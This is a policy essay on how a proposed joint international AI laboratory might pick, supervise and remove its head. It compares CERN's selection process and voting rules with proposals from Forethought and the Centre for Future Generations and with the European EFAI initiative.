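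In June 2026 the Council approved a revised strategy and set of objectives for 2026–2030, which looks like the five-year plan Thomson had promised. He has also been visiting the countries that would have to pay for the new collider. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW, 2026) reported on a talk he gave there about the LHC upgrade, the FCC and Austria's role at CERN. He first visited Bern as Director-General on 20 August, for a panel discussion with Swiss research policy institutions, according to *CERN's new Director-General visits Bern* (E2, 2026). He had promised to meet the Member States' representatives within six months of taking office. The Bern visit came almost eight months into his term, but he had probably met Swiss officials at CERN well before then, since their delegates attend every regular Council session.

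## Scientists as judges of candidates to lead a joint AI laboratory

At CERN, a committee made up mostly of physicists decides which three people the Member States may choose from. Several governments and research groups want states to set up a joint AI laboratory, and AI researchers could in principle shortlist candidates to lead it. But AI has far more private money at stake than particle physics, and much less agreement about what a laboratory should be trying to do.

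### What the proposals provide for

In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international AI safety project modelled partly on CERN, and Jason Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a secure multinational laboratory that alone could develop the most advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, proposed a CERN-like institution for AI in her political guidelines of 18 July 2024. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took up her proposal that September in *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path*.

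*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's detailed plan, describes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. A board of representatives from the member countries would appoint the laboratory's head, the Executive Director, and could replace them. The Executive Director would appoint and dismiss the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. CERN's Council appoints the directors itself, so a bad choice of head could do more damage in the AI laboratory, where the member countries would not vote on the other directors.

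The International Center for Future Generations' 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, asks for leaders who can attract top talent quickly. The web edition of the think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, adds that the founding team must combine "scientific excellence with political acumen and organisational expertise". But the board's listed powers do not include any way of finding such people. Two boards of independent experts would advise the member countries on the laboratory's mission, its safety and the release of its models, but their listed duties do not include assessing candidates for Executive Director.

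The research organisation Forethought prefers a different precedent. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system for the first 15 years. Six of COMSAT's 15 directors represented telecommunications carriers, six represented the general public, and the US President appointed three. The other member states had votes in Intelsat but no seats on COMSAT's board.

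Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty based on the precedent. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The member states would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop it. The treaty does not provide for a head of the project. The nearest equivalent to choosing one is the states' choice of company, and an executive whom that company had already picked would probably run the project day to day.

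The European Commission has so far concentrated on resources for researchers. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven large computing sites, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In October it launched a pledging scheme under the name RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), through which companies and foundations give scientists access to AI. The Centre for Future Generations had argued that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre Europe needs.

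The plan closest to becoming a laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the start of operations.

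That is four to seven months after the launch. CERN took more than seven months in 2024 to select Thomson after opening the search. Unless the seven governments already have someone in mind, they will have to run a much quicker search or begin with an interim head. An interim head who applied for the permanent post would have many of the advantages that Gianotti had in 2019.

### What AI researchers can judge

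The first argument for a scientist-led search is that scientists are better able to judge a candidate's competence. A ministry official who reads that a candidate "led" the development of an important AI system can't easily tell whether that person had the main ideas, managed the engineers or mostly dealt with investors. Other researchers often know, or know whom to ask.

Physicists can judge candidates more easily than AI researchers could, because the big experiments publish their results and thousands of people see how the leaders behave. Much of the best AI work happens inside companies. Forethought observed in 2025 that the leading developers were commercial and that private owners held almost all the specialised chips. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU's limit on computing investment at one of its "AI factories" was €400 million, enough for about 5,000 advanced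 chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

A professor who has never worked on large models can judge a candidate's papers, but may be unable to judge how well the candidate managed a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces such a model. The committee could test this by giving every candidate the same confidential exercise, such as a plan for a training run with a safety problem hidden in it, and asking what they would do. Someone would have to write a realistic exercise and keep it secret. Some eminent candidates would resent being tested, and one or two might withdraw.

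The second argument is that a written profile makes it harder for governments to give the post to a friend. CERN's requirement of expertise in particle physics or a closely related field does this fairly well, but the same requirement for artificial intelligence would exclude far fewer people. A statistician, a chip designer, the founder of a start-up and the official who wrote a national AI strategy could all claim to qualify. The laboratory could require something more specific, such as having led a team that trained or tested a large model. But most people who meet that condition have probably worked for one of a handful of companies, so a profile strict enough to prevent patronage would leave mostly candidates with commercial ties.

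A head with scientific standing would plausibly also find it easier to recruit, but the evidence from public AI bodies suggests that other things matter as much. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts the EU's AI Office, which struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which cut through red tape quickly. The think tank also regards competitive pay and enough computing power as essential. A famous researcher who could offer neither would probably lose staff to AI companies. CERN's history can't show whether scientific standing helps with recruitment, because every head has come from science or engineering.

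A director's scientific standing matters most when the director has to give governments bad news, such as that a model is too dangerous to release or that a training run has to stop. A respected scientist is more likely to convince them than an administrator who repeats what the staff have said. But if other respected scientists disagree in public, each government can choose the expert it likes. Independent audits would help no matter who led the laboratory, and Petropoulos and colleagues assign them to one of their expert boards.

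The think tank wants national political representatives on the governing board instead of scientists or industry leaders. It argues that AI is increasingly political and that a "politically neutral face" would open the way to backdoor influence. The same argument could count against having scientists judge candidates, because governments could privately lobby the members of a seemingly neutral search committee of eminent researchers. CERN reduces this risk by giving Council officers seats on the committee. An AI laboratory could do the same, and could also require committee members to record every contact with a government or company about a candidate. Keeping these records would be a nuisance in a small field where everyone talks to everyone, and people determined to lobby would do it through friends.

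### Shares, jobs and computing time

Commercial interests are a more serious problem for AI than for particle physics. CERN's judges may favour their own laboratory or country, but no company competes with CERN to build colliders, and a physicist doesn't get richer if CERN chooses a weak Director-General. An AI researcher with shares in a company that expects to compete with the joint laboratory would gain if the laboratory failed, and one with shares in a supplier would gain from a head who bought a lot from it. The stakes would be even higher under Forethought's plan, because the states would award a company the contract to develop AGI.

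Judges who own no shares in a company may still have reasons to please it. They may hope to return to work there, or have former students who work there. University researchers may also depend on companies for computing time, and those who do are not fully independent of them. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first seven organisations to make pledges under the EU's RAISE initiative. These pledges can include computing capacity and access to advanced models.

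The circle of experts is small even for people designing a public alternative. Petropoulos and colleagues thank 14 people for advice or comments on their blueprint, including a researcher at Google DeepMind and a former senior adviser at OpenAI. There is nothing wrong with this, and it probably improved the blueprint. But a search committee would need the same sort of people, and they would have votes rather than only giving advice.

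Intelsat's history suggests that commercial interests do not have to ruin a joint project. AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, had planned its own satellite system, and carriers like it held half the shares in COMSAT. According to Forethought, the US government still got the type of satellite it wanted rather than the type AT&T had been developing, and Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. But everyone knew how many directors represented the carriers and could allow for their interests, which is harder to do when a researcher holds undisclosed shares.

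An AI laboratory should therefore at least require judges to disclose their interests, which takes little effort. Disclosure alone doesn't solve much, because if nine of eleven judges disclose an interest, the chair can hardly exclude all nine and has to decide which interests matter.

Requiring judges to sell their shares would remove conflicts of interest more fully, but it could deter many from serving. Suppose a researcher holds €2 million of shares in a private AI company. The company may not let its staff sell whenever they like, and few people would give up such a sum to spend several months on a committee. The laboratory would be left with judges who had never worked at a leading company or had left long ago. Someone who left three years ago may know little about how companies now train their models.

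The rules could be stricter for the head than for the judges. The head will decide on contracts and the release of models for years, so it is reasonable to require them to sell every holding in AI developers and their suppliers before starting, and to stay away from those companies for a year or two after leaving. Some strong candidates would refuse, and others would want compensation, which would be hard to explain to taxpayers if it ran to millions.

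Judges could keep ordinary investment funds but could not hold shares in individual AI companies, or take a job at the laboratory or one of its main suppliers for two years. The job restriction would sometimes prevent the laboratory from hiring a good director, as it would have prevented CERN from hiring Eckhard Elsen. People who work at AI companies could give evidence about candidates but not vote. The committee would need witnesses from more than one company, since a company might praise an employee it wanted to lose or criticize one it wanted to keep.

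Investors' influence is harder to limit. If the reported figures for EFAI cover the same period, private partners have promised most of its initial money, and they may expect a say in who runs it. The Centre for Future Generations would give companies only an advisory role. That is safer for choosing a head, because an investor with a vote could help pick the person who later decides whether to buy its products, but companies may invest less as a result. EFAI could let investors suggest candidates and comment on the profile, as long as the committee publishes what they proposed.

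### Disagreement about risk and pace

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how fast anyone should develop it. This affects the choice of judges, because people tend to see good judgement in those who share their view. A committee might reject even a brilliant candidate who disagreed with it about whether loss of human control is a serious danger or science fiction.

Even the plans for a joint laboratory differ widely. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start and eventually be able to advance the world's most powerful systems. Forethought wants members to stop training the largest models outside the joint project, which would give the project a temporary monopoly and time to pause for months at critical points. But it also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger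 than companies would otherwise attempt. Judges are therefore hard to sort into "fast" and "slow" groups, and a committee that looked balanced on one question might be unbalanced on another.

CERN partly avoids this problem because physicists argue about the next collider mainly through the European Strategy rather than in the search for a Director-General. Member states of an AI laboratory could likewise agree on a policy about pace and risk before the search begins, and ask the committee who could best carry it out. But they would have to settle their most difficult disagreement without a head to help them, and AI might change enough in a year to make the policy obsolete.

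Petropoulos and colleagues propose something similar in their Responsible Governance Plan, which would specify beforehand which advances in AI should trigger new checks on the laboratory. However, the plan would need approval from both the board and the Executive Director, so the person it is meant to restrain could delay it. If the plan is to guide the search, the member countries should adopt a first version before they appoint anyone.

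The method of electing the scientific judges matters too. Suppose a scientific board of 20 has 11 members who want the laboratory to move quickly and nine who want more caution, and that it elects three members of the search committee. If everyone has three votes and votes with their group, the 11 can take all three seats. Under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each winner needs a set share of the votes, the larger group would get two seats and the smaller group one. But people might then begin to stand as representatives of a group, and some good judges who belong to neither would lose.

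The committee could also put the same written questions to every candidate and send the answers to the member states with the shortlist. One question should be what evidence would make them stop a training run that had already cost a billion euros. The member states would then see where the candidates disagree, instead of having the committee settle the disagreement. But candidates would have to commit themselves before they had worked at the laboratory, and a leaked answer could embarrass them with their current employer.

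### Security, safety and diplomacy

CERN's 2024 notice mentions safety only in the last of the Director-General's eight duties and does not mention security. This suits a laboratory that publishes its results. An AI laboratory would have to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding states, and giving those states' leaders switches that can shut down the data centres. The laboratory's head would have to make such arrangements work among governments that do not entirely trust one another.

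Few people have trained large models, protected secrets from foreign intelligence services and also negotiated with ministers. If the profile requires all three, the committee may find nobody, or may quietly decide which requirements to ignore. A better profile would require enough technical knowledge to challenge the staff and a strong record in management, security or diplomacy, and leave the remaining skills to the other directors. The laboratory would then depend on the head's willingness to listen to them. In the design by Petropoulos and colleagues, an Executive Director could dismiss a security director who kept objecting.

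How much the profile emphasizes science should also depend on what the laboratory does. If it does most of its research itself, the case for scientific judges is strong. If it hires companies to do it, as in Forethought's plan, its head will mostly negotiate contracts and check other people's work, and someone who has run a large procurement agency might do that better than a distinguished researcher.

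Specialists in safety and security should sit on the search committee, because AI researchers may not know what a good security record looks like. Each seat they take leaves one fewer for people who can judge the research, and safety researchers may have the same commercial ties as other AI researchers.

If the head needs a security clearance, a national security service can exclude a candidate without explaining why, which gives one government a secret veto. The laboratory could have two or more member states vet only the shortlisted candidates, and require any service that objects to give its reasons to the committee's chair. This would add weeks or months to the search, and some services would refuse to share what they knew.

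### A committee of eleven

The committee below is the same size as CERN's 2024 committee but has a different mix of members. It is designed for a laboratory with a council of member states, a scientific board, and a separate board for safety and security.

| Seats | Who appoints | What they mainly assess |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and vice-chair of the council (2) | Member states, by electing them to those offices | Diplomacy and independence from any one government |
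| Chair of the finance committee (1) | Member states, in the same way | Budgets and large contracts |
| Former head of another international laboratory (1) | The council directly | Management |
| AI researchers (3) | Scientific board, by single transferable vote | Technical record and ability to recruit |
| AI safety researcher (1) | Safety and security board | Testing of models and readiness to stop |
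| Information security specialist (1) | Safety and security board | Protection of models and secrets |
| AI researcher with no company ties for five years (1) | Members' national science academies, jointly | Independent check on technical claims |
| Lawyer who specialises in public ethics (1) | Members' national science academies, jointly | Financial interests and past conduct |

Five of the eleven would be AI researchers, if the safety researcher counts as one. That is a much smaller share than physicists had at CERN, because the job needs a wider range of skills and the risk of shared commercial interests is greater. A human resources expert could advise without a vote, as at CERN.

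Each name on the shortlist would need seven votes. The four members from the governments' side could not reach seven if only the safety and security board's members or only the academies' members joined them. The seven members whom the expert bodies appoint could shortlist someone without any government support, but only if all seven agreed. Any five members could block a candidate, so the committee might sometimes have to send the council two names instead of three.

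This arrangement would not work for the first search, because the two expert boards would not exist yet. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that member countries choose the first members of both boards in their plan. If a new laboratory did that before looking for a head, governments would have chosen nine of the eleven judges, directly or indirectly. For the first search, the science academies could instead name the three researchers as well as their own two members, which would give them five seats. National AI safety institutes, where they exist, could jointly name the two specialists. Because the institutes are government bodies, governments would in effect have six seats, one short of the seven they would need.

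Seven national academies would probably struggle to agree on five names before EFAI is due to open. Its governments could appoint an interim head for a year and bar that person from applying for the permanent post. Fewer strong candidates would want the job on those terms, and the interim head would still make some of the laboratory's most important early appointments.

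## Votes, terms and removal in a joint AI laboratory

A government that is outvoted on CERN's Director-General loses little, because CERN does no military work and publishes its results for everyone to read. A joint AI laboratory might hold systems that armed forces would want and companies would pay billions for. Its member states would therefore have far more to fear from a head who favoured one of them, and this would influence how they voted.

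### Secrets and nationality

A joint laboratory could copy CERN's ban on military work, but the ban would be hard to apply. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or an intelligence service break into someone else's. The head would often have to decide which requests to refuse. The laboratory would still have valuable secrets even if the armed forces stayed away, since Forethought expects people to use advanced AI mainly for commerce.

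METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how little of this knowledge a developer may be willing to share. METR, an independent tester of AI systems, had access to non-public information from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence for them.

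Delegates to a joint laboratory would have a similar problem. If twelve governments can read how the laboratory trains its models, any of them might leak the methods. If they can't, delegates have to judge the head's work from the head's own account. CERN's Convention lets a state withhold information for its own security, but an AI laboratory would also need rules on what it may withhold from its member states.

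CERN's 2024 vacancy notice set no condition on nationality. In an AI laboratory, the other states would want to know how the head's home government could put pressure on the head. It could appeal to patriotism, offer a good job afterwards or threaten prosecution under its secrecy laws. Article IX of CERN's Convention provides for agreements with each Member State on the legal immunities that the Director-General and staff need for their work. Such immunity would help the head of an AI laboratory refuse a demand from an intelligence service at home. It could also shield a head who had given secrets away, so the council should be able to lift it.

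The member states could bar nationals of the largest contributors from the post, but this would exclude many of the best-qualified people if those countries also have the leading AI companies. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. According to Telecompaper, one aim of EFAI, the new European laboratory, is to rely less on American and Chinese providers. Its governments may therefore worry more about a Dutch candidate's fifteen years at an American company than about whether the head is Dutch or Polish.

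Limiting what the head can do alone would probably help more than a rule on nationality. If Forethought's idea of dividing the encrypted model weights proved technically feasible, six of the nine founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The head could not then give a model to a friendly government without that agreement. But the head would still know how the laboratory had trained the model, and that knowledge cannot be divided in the same way.

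The laboratory would also need help from national security services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without government help. The obvious country to provide this help would be the one with the main data centre. Its security service would then work with the head every week, whatever the head's nationality, and the other members would need a way to find out what they discussed.

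### Twelve states, two of which pay 70%

Suppose that twelve states found a laboratory. Two of them, A and B, each pay 35% of the cost, and the other ten pay 3% each. The imbalance is much greater than at CERN, where the largest contributor pays about a fifth. The table shows the smallest groups that could appoint or block a head under four voting rules, if an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

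| Majority needed | Who can appoint | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all states | Any eight states | Any five states |
| Two-thirds of contributions | A and B | A alone or B alone |
| Two-thirds of states and two-thirds of contributions | A, B and any six others | A alone, B alone or any five states |
| Two-thirds of states and more than half of contributions | A, B and any six others, or one of the two and any seven others | A and B together, or any five states |

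Under CERN's rule, which requires the votes of two-thirds of all states, eight small states that pay 24% of the cost could impose a head on A and B, which pay 70%. This would be unwise, because A and B could leave. A large contributor that left CERN would have no comparable collider at home, but A or B might be able to build advanced AI without the others. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes in its proposed project partly because the United States would most likely dominate AI without the project anyway.

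If no candidate got eight votes, the council could appoint an acting head, presumably by a simple majority, as at CERN. Seven small states with 21% of the budget could then put someone in charge of a system that A and B regard as a matter of national security. A and B would be very unlikely to accept this.

Weighting votes by contribution goes too far the other way. With a two-thirds threshold, a candidate would win if and only if both A and B voted for them, so the other ten states would pay 30% of the cost but could never change the result. If A and B disagreed, the ten couldn't settle the matter even by all voting with one of them, because together they would have only 65% of the votes.

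Small changes in each state's share of the budget can also shift a lot of power. If A paid 40% and B paid 30%, A would still have a veto but B would not, and A could appoint a head over B's objection with the votes of nine small states. Every budget dispute would then be partly about who becomes the next head.

Money is also an incomplete measure of what a state contributes. Forethought includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the founding members because advanced chips depend on their industries. A country that paid 3% but supplied machines nobody else could make could stall the project, regardless of its formal vote.

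In Forethought's plan, most decisions need only a simple majority of the weighted votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought's examples of major decisions are the aims and values that developers build into the models, the release of model weights, and deployment. The examples do not include choosing the company that develops the AI, which is the closest thing in the plan to choosing a head. Forethought argues that giving the other countries real influence over only a few decisions makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. That may be right, but the other countries would then have to accept the United States' choice of company.

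Forethought reserves 23% of the shares for later sale to countries and companies, and companies get no votes. If companies bought all of these shares and the count left them out, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the requirement that five other founding members agree would then stop it from making major decisions alone.

A double majority prevents both kinds of imposition. Article V of CERN's Convention already requires one in some cases. If a decision needs two-thirds of all Member States and directly concerns a particular programme, it also needs two-thirds of the states taking part in that programme. In the twelve-state laboratory, a strict double majority of two-thirds of states and two-thirds of contributions would give the head very broad support, but it would also let A or B hold out indefinitely for its own candidate.

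The version that requires only half of the contributions looks better. A could not veto B's candidate if seven other states supported that person, but A and B could together block a head whom neither would trust. Five small states could still block a deal between A and B, but deadlock would be less likely than under the strict version.

The founders could also limit the imbalance in contributions. CERN's Convention lets the Council cap the share of a programme's cost that any one state must pay. With a cap of 25%, A and B would pay half between them and the others 5% each. Even if votes were weighted by contribution, A and B would then need four other states to reach two-thirds. But if the laboratory cost €10 billion a year, each small state would have to pay €500 million instead of €300 million, and some would rather pay less and have less influence.

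Under CERN's rule, a candidate to head EFAI would need votes from five of its seven countries, and three countries could block the appointment. If the European Commission also had a vote, a candidate would need six of eight votes, and three could still block. In either case, France and Germany together could not appoint a head, but they could block one with the support of one other member.

Whatever majority they require, the states should decide before the first search what happens if no candidate reaches it. A government that wants slower progress has a reason to keep blocking candidates if an acting head can't start new training runs, and so does the government that most likes the acting head if that person has full powers. A reasonable compromise would let an acting head keep existing systems running or stop them, but require the council's approval for a larger training run or the release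 of a new model. Lowering the majority after several failed ballots would end a deadlock sooner, but a group with a bare majority could then wait for the lower threshold.

### Twenty-one months and six doublings

CERN opened its last search for a Director-General in March 2024, and Thomson took office about 21 months later. AI changes a great deal in that time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and put those of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

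At a constant pace, the length of the tasks that models can manage would double almost six times in 21 months, an increase of nearly 60 times. If models could manage 27-hour tasks when a search opened, newer models could manage tasks of about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work, by the new head's first day.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would mean five to six and a half doublings in 21 months. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change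 the doubling time. Nobody knows whether the pace will stay constant for another 21 months.

Catching up would also become cheaper for rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Over 21 months it would fall to about a seventh. A company that could not afford to match the laboratory's best model at the start of the search might easily afford to match that model by the time the new head arrived.

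CERN's timetable would be less of a problem for an AI laboratory than these figures suggest, because the laboratory would always have a head who could respond to events. But the choice of successor would go out of date, since the council would have approved the criteria 21 months before the new head started and compared the candidates' plans almost 14 months before.

That last interval also takes up most of the time. CERN's search and selection took seven and a half months, or about two doublings, and the wait for the new term took nearly four more doublings. An AI laboratory that wanted to move faster should therefore shorten the wait first and leave the committee enough time to check candidates' records.

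A new head of an AI laboratory would have at least as much to learn as Thomson did in his handover year, including who can decrypt what and which governments distrust each other. Someone who took over during a dangerous training run after only two weeks' handover could easily make a serious mistake, so three months might be a sensible minimum. The new head could start with the existing directors and replace them during the first half-year. This would be less comfortable than starting with a chosen team, as Thomson did, but much quicker.

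If the laboratory kept a standing search committee and an up-to-date profile, it could allow six weeks for applications, eight for assessment and security vetting, and two for governments to consult before the vote. With a three-month handover, the whole process would take about seven months, or two doublings. But this schedule would leave small ministries little time to form a view, vetting might overrun, and a candidate whose contract required six months' notice could not start on time. The designated head should also see no secrets before leaving their old employer, so a late departure would shorten the handover.

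Even with a shorter search, an AI laboratory needs someone who can take over within hours if the head dies, resigns or has to leave at once. CERN has no automatic successor. The laboratory's council could appoint a standing deputy from a different country than the head, by the same majority. The deputy would need full access to the laboratory's secrets, so one more person could leak them. An ambitious deputy might also undermine the head, and governments would find it easier to dismiss a head if they already liked the replacement. Limiting the deputy to six months in charge and barring them from being a candidate in the next search would reduce the temptation to undermine the head, but it would also make the job less attractive.

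### How long a head should serve

A five-year term spans almost 17 doublings at METR's rate, far beyond what anyone can sensibly forecast, so the states would be choosing a person for a job they could not describe. This is a good argument for a shorter, renewable term, perhaps three years, so that the states could change to someone with different skills.

But renewal gives governments leverage over the head just when the head may need to refuse them. Suppose that in the third year A wants the laboratory to release a model that A's industry badly needs, and the head refuses because tests suggest that the model could help people make biological weapons. If the head is about to seek a second term under the strict double majority, A can block it with its vote alone. Under CERN's two-thirds rule, A would need four other states to vote with it. That protects the head better, but the risk is still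 enough to make a head cautious about offending any government.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the Director-General of its proposed agency a four-year term, renewable once. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could recall the Director-General. The agency would enforce a halt rather than build AI, so its head would face different temptations from the head of a joint laboratory. Still, a Director-General who wanted a second term would have good reason to avoid an awkward finding about either country.

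A single term of four or five years seems the better choice for a joint AI laboratory. A head who can't be reappointed has nothing to gain from the council by approving a risky release, although a government could still hint at a good job afterwards. However, a very good head would also have to leave, possibly at a bad time. The council could allow one extension of up to a year to finish a particular piece of work, as CERN did for Heuer during the LHC shutdown, but even this would give the head some reason to please governments towards the end of the term. The states would also need a workable way to remove an unsuitable head before the term expires.

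### Removing a head

Under CERN's dismissal rule, it would take eight votes to remove the head of the twelve-state laboratory. If A and B wanted to remove the head over a cancelled release, they would have to persuade six other governments. If votes were weighted by contribution, A and B could do it by themselves. The head's independence would therefore depend much more on the voting rule than on whether the treaty listed grounds for dismissal.

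A list of grounds for removal would give only modest protection. "Serious failure of duty" could cover a safety decision that cost the members a billion euros, if the governments that lost the money also decided what counted as serious. An independent tribunal could judge more fairly, but it might take months, and in the meantime the laboratory would have a head whom most members wanted to remove.

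There is also a strong case for leaving the removal power broad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that if a private company built AI far more capable than people, perhaps one to ten individuals would control it. A joint laboratory is supposed to avoid this, but its head could become one of very few people with such control. That person could secretly help one government, enrich a company or use the system to make their own removal harder. Evidence of this might be incomplete, classified or stored in records that the head's own staff managed. If states had to prove misconduct before removing the head, they might not manage it until the damage was done.

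This argument is convincing about access to the system but less so about ending the appointment, because a head who has lost all access can do little harm while the council investigates. The treaty could let a simple majority of states, seven of the twelve, suspend the head for 30 days on suspicion alone. The deputy would take over at once, and the head would return unless eight states voted for dismissal within that time. Governments could abuse this as well, but they would get only a month under a deputy they had all helped to choose.

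An AI laboratory must be able to suspend its head quickly. It could copy CERN's provision for emergency sessions without the usual notice period. CERN's Rules also allow secret ballots by secure electronic means when the Council meets remotely, and a similar rule could let delegates vote within a day. Delegates would need authority to vote without waiting for a cabinet meeting at home. At CERN, notice of the session would go out through the head's office, but the laboratory should send it another way.

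The majority for dismissal should also differ from the majority for appointment. Under the strict double majority, A alone could block the dismissal of a head secretly working for A. Under the milder version, A and B together could block the dismissal of a head who served them both. If dismissal depended only on the number of states, a head helping A would stay in office only if four other governments also refused to vote for removal.

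Governments may be able to stop a dangerous system without dismissing anyone. With the shutdown switches in Forethought's plan, a state that suspected misuse could act in minutes and argue later about whether to dismiss the laboratory's head. But if one government could use its switch without the others' consent, it could threaten to do so whenever it disliked a decision.

The rules could treat stopping a training run differently from releasing a model. The laboratory can restart, at a cost, a run it stopped by mistake, but it can't recall model weights once other people have copied them. So the head could be allowed to stop a run alone, while a release would need approval from both the head and the council. If the council dismissed the head after a stop, the stop should remain in force until the laboratory's safety and security board had examined the evidence, so that governments could not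 get the model sooner by removing the head.

A head who expected dismissal for poor management might order a stop to look principled. A 30-day deadline for the board's verdict would limit the damage. The council should also have to give its reasons for a dismissal in writing and publish as much of them as secrecy allows. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended heavily on it. The safety and security board could publish the same two facts about a dismissal, so that outsiders would know how much of the case they had not seen.
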